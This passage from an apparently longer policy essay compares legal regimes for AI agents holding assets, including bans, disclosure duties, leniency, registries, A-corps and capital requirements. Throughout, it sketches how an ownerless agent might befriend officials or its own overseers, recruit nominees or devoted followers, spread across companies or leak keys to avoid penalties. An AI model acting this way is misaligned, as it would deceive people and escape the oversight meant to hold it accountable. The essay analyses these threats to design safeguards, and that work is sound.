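| Conflict-of-interest rules | Require her to declare the offer or leave the case | Rarely cover it, since she has no financial interest |
| Lobbying registers | Catch some of the firm's paid lobbyists | Nobody is paid to lobby |
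| Confidentiality and records rules | Catch her if she passes files to the firm | Catch her if she discusses live cases with it |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Applies only if the firm uses AI to manipulate her | Could apply, if somebody answers for the system |

Bribery law works on the first approach even though the briber is software. American federal law punishes an official who corruptly accepts anything of value in return for an official act, and prosecutors can convict her without a human briber. The payment also leaves a bank record. Conflict-of-interest law goes further, because it doesn't require proof of a bargain. An American federal employee negotiating a job with a firm may not work on a matter that affects its finances.

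These rules still allow a good deal of influence. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists, for example, covers only approaches to ministers and the most senior civil servants, so nobody would have to register a meeting with an inspector. An AI system with money could also fund research or hire the inspector's former colleagues, as an owner with a stake in regulation might well do.

The second approach breaks few rules until the official says something confidential. The impartiality rules for American federal employees list relatives, household members, recent employers and business contacts, and mostly leave other relationships to the employee's judgement. The rules can also miss a close human friend, but an official can have only so many close friends, whereas one AI system can talk to every inspector in the country. The EU's AI Act, the rule most directly aimed at this behaviour, prohibits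 AI systems that have the effect of manipulating people, even unintentionally, as Chang and colleagues note. But its duties fall on whoever supplies or uses the system, so the regulator has nobody to fine if nobody controls the agent.

Records of officials' chatbot use are supposed to fill part of this gap, but so far they don't. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, looked at Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, a journalist obtained seven of a minister's prompts, which were fairly trivial, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

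Nothing suggests that any chatbot was trying to influence either minister. Marsh is more worried about accidental influence. In AlgorithmWatch's small tests, telling a model which politician would read its answer could reverse its assessment of the evidence, even when the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. An official checking for invented facts wouldn't notice this, since every fact in the answer might be true.

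We also don't know how much a long relationship adds to an AI system's influence. In the 2025 experiments, giving models participants' views, and in some cases their age, politics and other details, raised persuasion by less than half a point on average. But all the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the trials didn't measure the effect of trust built over, say, a year of evening conversations.

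An AI system that owns assets can use both approaches, making the job offer and running the evening assistant, and has the money to do so. A ban on ownership removes the offer, at least on paper, and leaves the assistant as it was. To show that a ban makes officials less safe, its opponents would need evidence that agents barred from owning assets become so much better at the second approach that this outweighs losing the first. No experiment has compared the two approaches.

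Public bribery and conflict-of-interest laws mostly don't cover the engineers who oversee AI systems, because they work for private companies. Talking to the system may also be their job, which gives even a system with no money the contact that an inspector's assistant would need a year to build. The nearest existing safeguard is in accounting, where American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, whether or not anyone has paid a bribe. A company could rotate its overseers in the same way, or stop the system from remembering them between conversations. Rotation would be less effective for an inspector, who can take her assistant to her next post.

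## How the rules around intermediaries change the comparison

Bribery law can hold an inspector liable because it puts duties on her personally. The Idaho and Utah statutes put no duties on people who help an AI system, and an ownership ban written the same way wouldn't either. Such a ban may be less safe than letting AI systems own assets under strict conditions, but a ban with strong rules for helpers may be safer than either.

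### A ban with no duties on helpers

If the law only bars AI systems from owning assets, an agent that persuades one person to open an account gets most of what ownership would have given it. Like the bookkeeper, the account holder and his bank have nothing to report until the agent commits a separate crime.

The agent's victims can sue the front man, but he may have no money to pay them. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (published in Pearson's newsletter, soniafpearson), think an agent might well pick a front man with little money, since no government wants to stop poor people from opening accounts. The front man couldn't recover his own losses either if the only thing he could sue were the account, which he already owns.

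Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A lawsuit deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. Suppose a nominee with $8,000 in savings faces a 20% chance of losing a $500,000 lawsuit. If he could pay the full amount, his expected loss would be $100,000, and he would want at least that much to lend his name. Because he can lose only his savings, his expected loss is $1,600, so an agent could recruit him for $2,000.

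### A ban with disclosure duties and liability

A stronger ban would require anyone holding assets for an AI system to declare the arrangement, and would make them legally responsible for harm the system does with those assets. Hiding an AI system's account would be an offence, so the bookkeeper's colleagues, bank and family could report it as readily as she could.

The agent would still need people, but it would need different things from them. If it had nothing to hide, it would need someone willing to take public responsibility for it, and that person would probably want to know what it does. Otherwise, it would need someone willing to break the law. It could pay more, look for people too desperate to worry about penalties, or turn to devoted followers, who may fear prosecution less than losing the relationship. Liability should therefore reduce the number of helpers, but those who remain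 may be the easiest to manipulate.

A courier who didn't know that the client was an AI shouldn't be liable, but a law that punishes only people who knew gives everyone a reason not to ask. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect many firms to choose "comfortable ignorance" unless the law requires them to check. They also point out that American rules on reporting a company's real owners currently exempt companies formed in the United States. A US disclosure duty for AI systems would therefore have to start almost from nothing.

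### When reporting means confessing

A nominee who has kept an agent's account for a year may begin to suspect that the agent is defrauding people. Under a bare ban he can tell the police, probably without being arrested, but under the stronger ban he would be confessing to a crime.

Let *F* be the penalty, *q* the chance that somebody else exposes him, and *λ* the share of the penalty that the law waives if he comes forward. Staying silent costs him *qF* on average, and reporting costs him (1 − *λ*)*F*. He will report only if his conscience, his anger at the agent or a reward is worth more to him than

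(1 − *λ* − *q*) × *F*.

With *q* at 5%, his reason to report has to be worth at least this much:

| Leniency for people who come forward | Penalty of $5,000 | Penalty of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,750 | $47,500 |
| Half the penalty | $2,250 | $22,500 |
| The whole penalty | Nothing: reporting saves him $250 | Nothing: reporting saves him $2,500 |

Without leniency, a penalty ten times as high makes it ten times as hard for an intermediary to come forward. With full leniency, a higher penalty instead encourages him to report, because he has more to lose if someone else reports first.

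People who turned the agent down have committed no crime, so penalties don't discourage them from reporting it. In the invented example where 10% of the people an agent approached agreed and 2% reported it, the agent filled one role 83% of the time and five roles 40% of the time. If the threat of prosecution cut the share who agreed to 2% and the reporting rate stayed the same, those figures would fall to 50% and 3%. Liability makes recruiting riskier for the agent, but it also makes the people it has already recruited less likely to expose it.

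Competition authorities have the same difficulty with cartels, which are secret agreements between firms to fix prices or divide up markets. Often only the members can prove that a cartel exists, and each of them is guilty. Leniency programmes let the first member to confess escape punishment. The United States introduced one in 1978, but prosecutors could still choose who would benefit, and only about one firm a year applied. In 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for a firm that confessed before any investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated. By the department's count, applications rose to more than one a month.

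More leniency applications don't prove that there are fewer cartels, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead looked at how the number of discoveries changed over time. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump at first. If it also discourages firms from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Twenty years of American cases fitted this pattern. Miller estimates that leniency cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. These estimates depend on his model's assumptions, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s could explain part of the effect.

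The European Union's first leniency programme, from 1996, left more to officials' discretion. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found that it sped up investigations but found no clear evidence that it deterred cartels. Like a cartel member, a nominee would need to know in advance what penalty he would face if he confessed.

A laboratory experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, suggests that leniency alone may not be enough. Participants played rival firms that could agree on prices. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but the surviving cartels charged more. Leniency deterred still more cartels, but prices came down only when participants also received a reward for reporting.

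The comparison with cartels is weakest for an agent with a single nominee. Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first, but a lone nominee has only his bank to worry about. If an agent has twenty nominees and each has a 5% chance of confessing, any one of them faces a 62% chance that at least one of the other nineteen will confess. Even a leniency offer that only halved the penalty would then make reporting the better choice. The agent could prevent this by never letting its nominees learn about one another, so the authorities would have to publicise the offer widely.

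Leniency from prosecutors doesn't stop victims from suing. Under a 2004 US law meant to encourage confessions, cartel members who qualify for leniency pay ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they help the victims with their lawsuits. A nominee whose account an agent used for thousands of frauds would need this sort of protection even more than a large company does. Leniency could also make recruitment easier, because an agent could tell nervous candidates that they can always confess later. Making recruits hand over their fees and protecting only the first to come forward would limit this. Neither measure would work on a devoted follower, who doesn't want to report the agent.

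### Refusing agents without registration

Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center would put the duty on the firms that agents deal with. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises her argument. For two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. They have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. Some AI agents act without such an officeholder.

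Rajagopalan divides agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests each group against five legal routes to compensation, such as negligence and product liability. All five fail for the last group because there is nobody to hold responsible. Legal personhood would provide a defendant to name in the lawsuit, but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the agent.

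Her alternative borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and lorries, and has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. An agent would show its identifier whenever it acted. An agent without one would be, in words that Cowen and Pearson quote, a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful, and every compliant provider may refuse it". An ownership ban could include all six layers, since a person is at the end of the chain.

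A host could then turn away and report an agent just for being unregistered, without having to judge whether it was doing anything wrong, and victims could sue the person named in the register. An agent that persuaded somebody would gain either a sponsor, who registers it and accepts responsibility, or a customer who rents the server in his own name and hides the agent.

Cowen and Pearson consider making anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for its conduct. That would deter most firms, but it could again discourage confession. A hosting company that finds it has been serving an unregistered agent for six months would have a reason to delete its logs, so firms that come forward would need leniency as well.

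The ship comparison also applies to compensation. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe how a court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, then sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its core software. But unlike a ship, software can be copied, and a copy might keep running elsewhere.

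Shipping also shows how registration can fail. Lloyd's List uncovered a network of more than 50 fraudulent flag registries that supplied fake certificates on request. Some ships switched registries within days, so by the time anyone identified a false registration, the ship already had a new one. In January 2025, one vessel was using several tracking devices to pose as three. International law lets any country enforce its laws against a falsely flagged ship, but somebody has to notice the false flag first. An AI agent could change its registration much faster than a ship can.

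Other proposals rely on registers. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) lists registration of autonomous agents among the basic legal machinery that governments need. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would register agents as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* models its agent register partly on corporate registration and securities identifiers. None of this exists at scale, and AI Frontiers notes that the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still missing.

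### Ball's identifiers

Dean Ball's scheme in Hyperdimensional also gives every agent a permanent identifier, which he compares to an American Social Security number. Unlike Rajagopalan, he would let agents with no human owner have an identifier and trade lawfully. An agent working for a person would carry an identifier that leads back to that person, so people would need identifiers too. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and the system could confirm that a human runs a social media account without revealing who. He would not allow anonymous access to large amounts of computing power or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA.

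A law-abiding agent would have little need to act under a human's name under these rules, because it could buy computing power under its own identifier. It would need to persuade people mainly when an activity required a responsible human. Ball suggests, for example, that only agents connected to such a human might be allowed to operate construction equipment, so an ownerless agent that wanted to use a bulldozer would need someone to take responsibility for it. A blacklisted agent would need a human for almost everything, and unless it could get off the blacklist, it would have nothing more to lose by deceiving people.

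Anyone who dealt with an agent could report its identifier. Victims could sue the agent's user, if it had one. The authorities could freeze an ownerless agent's assets, but no human would be answerable.

Ball also raises the idea of tying identifiers to a whole model family, so that crimes by some agents would get all ownerless agents of that family blacklisted. He hopes this would give AI systems that do research a reason to align their successors well, though he thinks the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. Collective punishment would create the same conflict that a guilty nominee faces, because honest agents of the same family would be most likely to notice a crime early but could lose their own livelihoods by reporting it.

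### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court may need to establish for an AI system. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They give the example of a shop employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only the shop, the employee would have little reason to hold back.

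Thick identity is hard to establish because agents copy themselves, split up tasks and disappear. Arbel and colleagues would avoid having to count them through their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager. The manager can issue limited permissions, so that one copy may only read network settings while another may spend up to $100. Every action carries a signature that the other party can check against a public register. Anything done with a valid key counts as the company's act, and the company can't blame a rogue copy.

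The prediction that such companies would come to respond to fines like single agents rests partly on the expectation that A-corps that shared their keys with systems that had other goals would squander their money and fail. This would favor companies controlled by systems with shared goals, but not necessarily honest companies.

An A-corp's owner can take out all its assets and close it, so the AI system running it gains by persuading one person, the owner, to leave the money in. It could do this by earning good profits or by becoming the owner's confidant. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might even let a successful AI spend some of the money on its own goals.

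Hired workers would be better off than they are on RentAHuman, because the credentials would show that they were dealing with an AI-run company. They could report its registration number, and investigators could trace the owner, much as a bank can identify a cardholder when the shop can't. Victims could sue the company, but the owner would normally lose only what he had invested. Courts could make him pay more if he had used the company to hide a fraud or given it too little money.

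Arbel and colleagues favour this limit on liability partly because it would encourage people to register. They point out that everyone who makes or uses an AI agent has a reason to keep its actions hard to trace. But limited liability gives an owner who has put in $1,000 little reason to watch the company closely. Arbel and colleagues would consider wider liability if experience showed a need for it.

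The A-corp proposal would eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that act in public, because too few people are expected to register voluntarily, and would punish firms that don't check for them. An agent without a human owner would then have to recruit one before it could do lawful business. In this respect, a compulsory A-corp is close to a ban on AI owning assets combined with a disclosure requirement, and the human owner could be a nominee.

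Cowen and Pearson doubt that the company would hold on to the agent. Arbel and colleagues reply that dividing a business into endless companies is impractical, noting that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an untethered agent may have no large business to disrupt. It could spread its activity over many A-corps so that a penalty against one would do little damage, or it could leak its key so that the signature no longer identified anybody.

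### A capital requirement

Cowen and Pearson's own idea is to require untethered agents to hold money that a court could take. They offer it as an exploratory test and don't recommend it. They base it on the rule that banks must keep capital of their own at risk, which is meant to make banks more cautious. The capital could also compensate victims, even if it didn't change the agent's behaviour.

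An agent would have to acquire the money before it could register, so it would either have operated outside the system already or have talked somebody into a loan. Cowen and Pearson consider compulsory insurance as an alternative, as with cars. Insurers would then have a reason to investigate agents and refuse the dangerous ones. This works only if an agent's record follows it, because an agent that could abandon its legal identity after a claim would get a clean record each time.

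Persuasion would therefore be most useful to the agent at the start, when it needs a loan, and again whenever it wants to keep money out of a court's reach. Cowen and Pearson worry that an agent would pay someone to open an account and use them as a legal and financial shield. A capital requirement makes this more attractive. If an agent has to set aside $50,000 that it could otherwise invest at 10% a year, complying costs it $5,000 a year, so a nominee who charges $2,000 a year saves it $3,000. The more capital the law requires, the more an agent can afford to pay a nominee.

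Their other main worry is that the agents that most want money would gain the most. Two agents might each have $1,000 a month left after paying for computing. One saves all of it and reaches the $50,000 requirement in just over four years. The other spends $900 a month on the work it cares about and takes more than 41 years. Insurance would help the second agent, but over time agents that want little besides money would still own most of the capital. Cowen and Pearson add that an agent can come to treat a fine as a price, and ask only whether breaking the rule is worth paying it.

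They think reputation may help, because people usually build wealth through repeated dealings, and an agent that cheats may lose its trading partners. That only works if the partners can recognise the same agent next time, so the design still depends on registration.

### Rules that people and agents can get around together

All six designs treat AI systems differently from people in some respect, and Cowen and Pearson think any rule that does this will be hard to enforce. People can act for agents, agents can act for people, and an agent may be able to pass as a person. People could also pose as AI systems. For example, a swindler who wanted the A-corp's limited liability could make the decisions himself and sign them with an AI manager's key.

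The economist James Broughel accepts that some agents will escape the rules but doesn't think this makes them pointless. Criminals already fake identities and hide behind empty companies, but nobody concludes that banks should stop checking customers. He argues that regulators should judge a set of rules by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. If a capital rule or a register makes a moderately careless agent more careful, it does some good even if the worst agents ignore it.

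Broughel also defends enforcement through the firms that AI agents depend on. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Justice Department pressured banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. He thinks the operation was wrong because of the targets it chose and because no statute supported it. An openly enacted law against conduct that nobody defends would be different, and when an agent has no owner, the bank or hosting company may be the only party the law can reach.

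His standard is reasonable, but in this dispute it should be applied to recruitment. A registration rule that deters careful agents but not skilled manipulators could improve average behaviour while giving the manipulators a larger share of the recruitment that remains. Broughel himself says that the burden of compliance falls only on the compliant. The rule helps if it also makes hiding difficult, which depends on what the agent has to buy. An agent needs to form a company only once, so one careless provider is enough, but it needs computing power every month. If an illicit host had a 5% chance of closing each month, it would have only about a 16% chance of lasting three years, so the agent would have to keep finding new ones.

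Broughel's proposal for a small fee on agents' transactions has a similar limit, because it could stop an agent from pestering millions of people but wouldn't stop one that needs a single accomplice. He compares the fee to charging a penny for each email, which would ruin spammers and hardly affect anyone else. An agent would probably find a careless company provider with 25 emails, which would cost 25 cents at that rate. Even 19,000 conversations in search of one devoted follower would cost only $190 in fees.

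The designs therefore differ more in what an agent needs from people, and in who is left to notice harm or pay for it, than in whether it needs people.

| Rules | What an AI system gains by persuading people | Who can report it | Whom victims can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ban | An account, company or server in one person's name | Anyone who spots a separate crime, since the arrangement is lawful | The helper, who may have no money |
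| Ban with disclosure duties and liability | The same, from someone who will either answer for it publicly or break the law | Anyone who learns of a hidden arrangement, and the helper too if leniency protects him | The helper, and others who knowingly took part |
| Refusal of unregistered agents | A sponsor who registers it, or a person who poses as the customer | Hosts, banks and other firms that check the register | The registered human, and possibly firms that served an unregistered agent |
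| Persistent identifiers | Little for lawful business, but a great deal once it is on the blacklist | Anyone who sees its identifier | The user, if it has one; otherwise nobody, though the authorities can freeze its assets |
| A-corp | An owner, and the owner's agreement to leave money in the company | Workers, customers and the owner | The company, and the owner up to his investment, or beyond it in cases of abuse |
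| Capital requirement | A first loan, or a person who shields its money from the courts | Insurers and firms that check its capital | The agent up to its capital, and its insurer if it has one |
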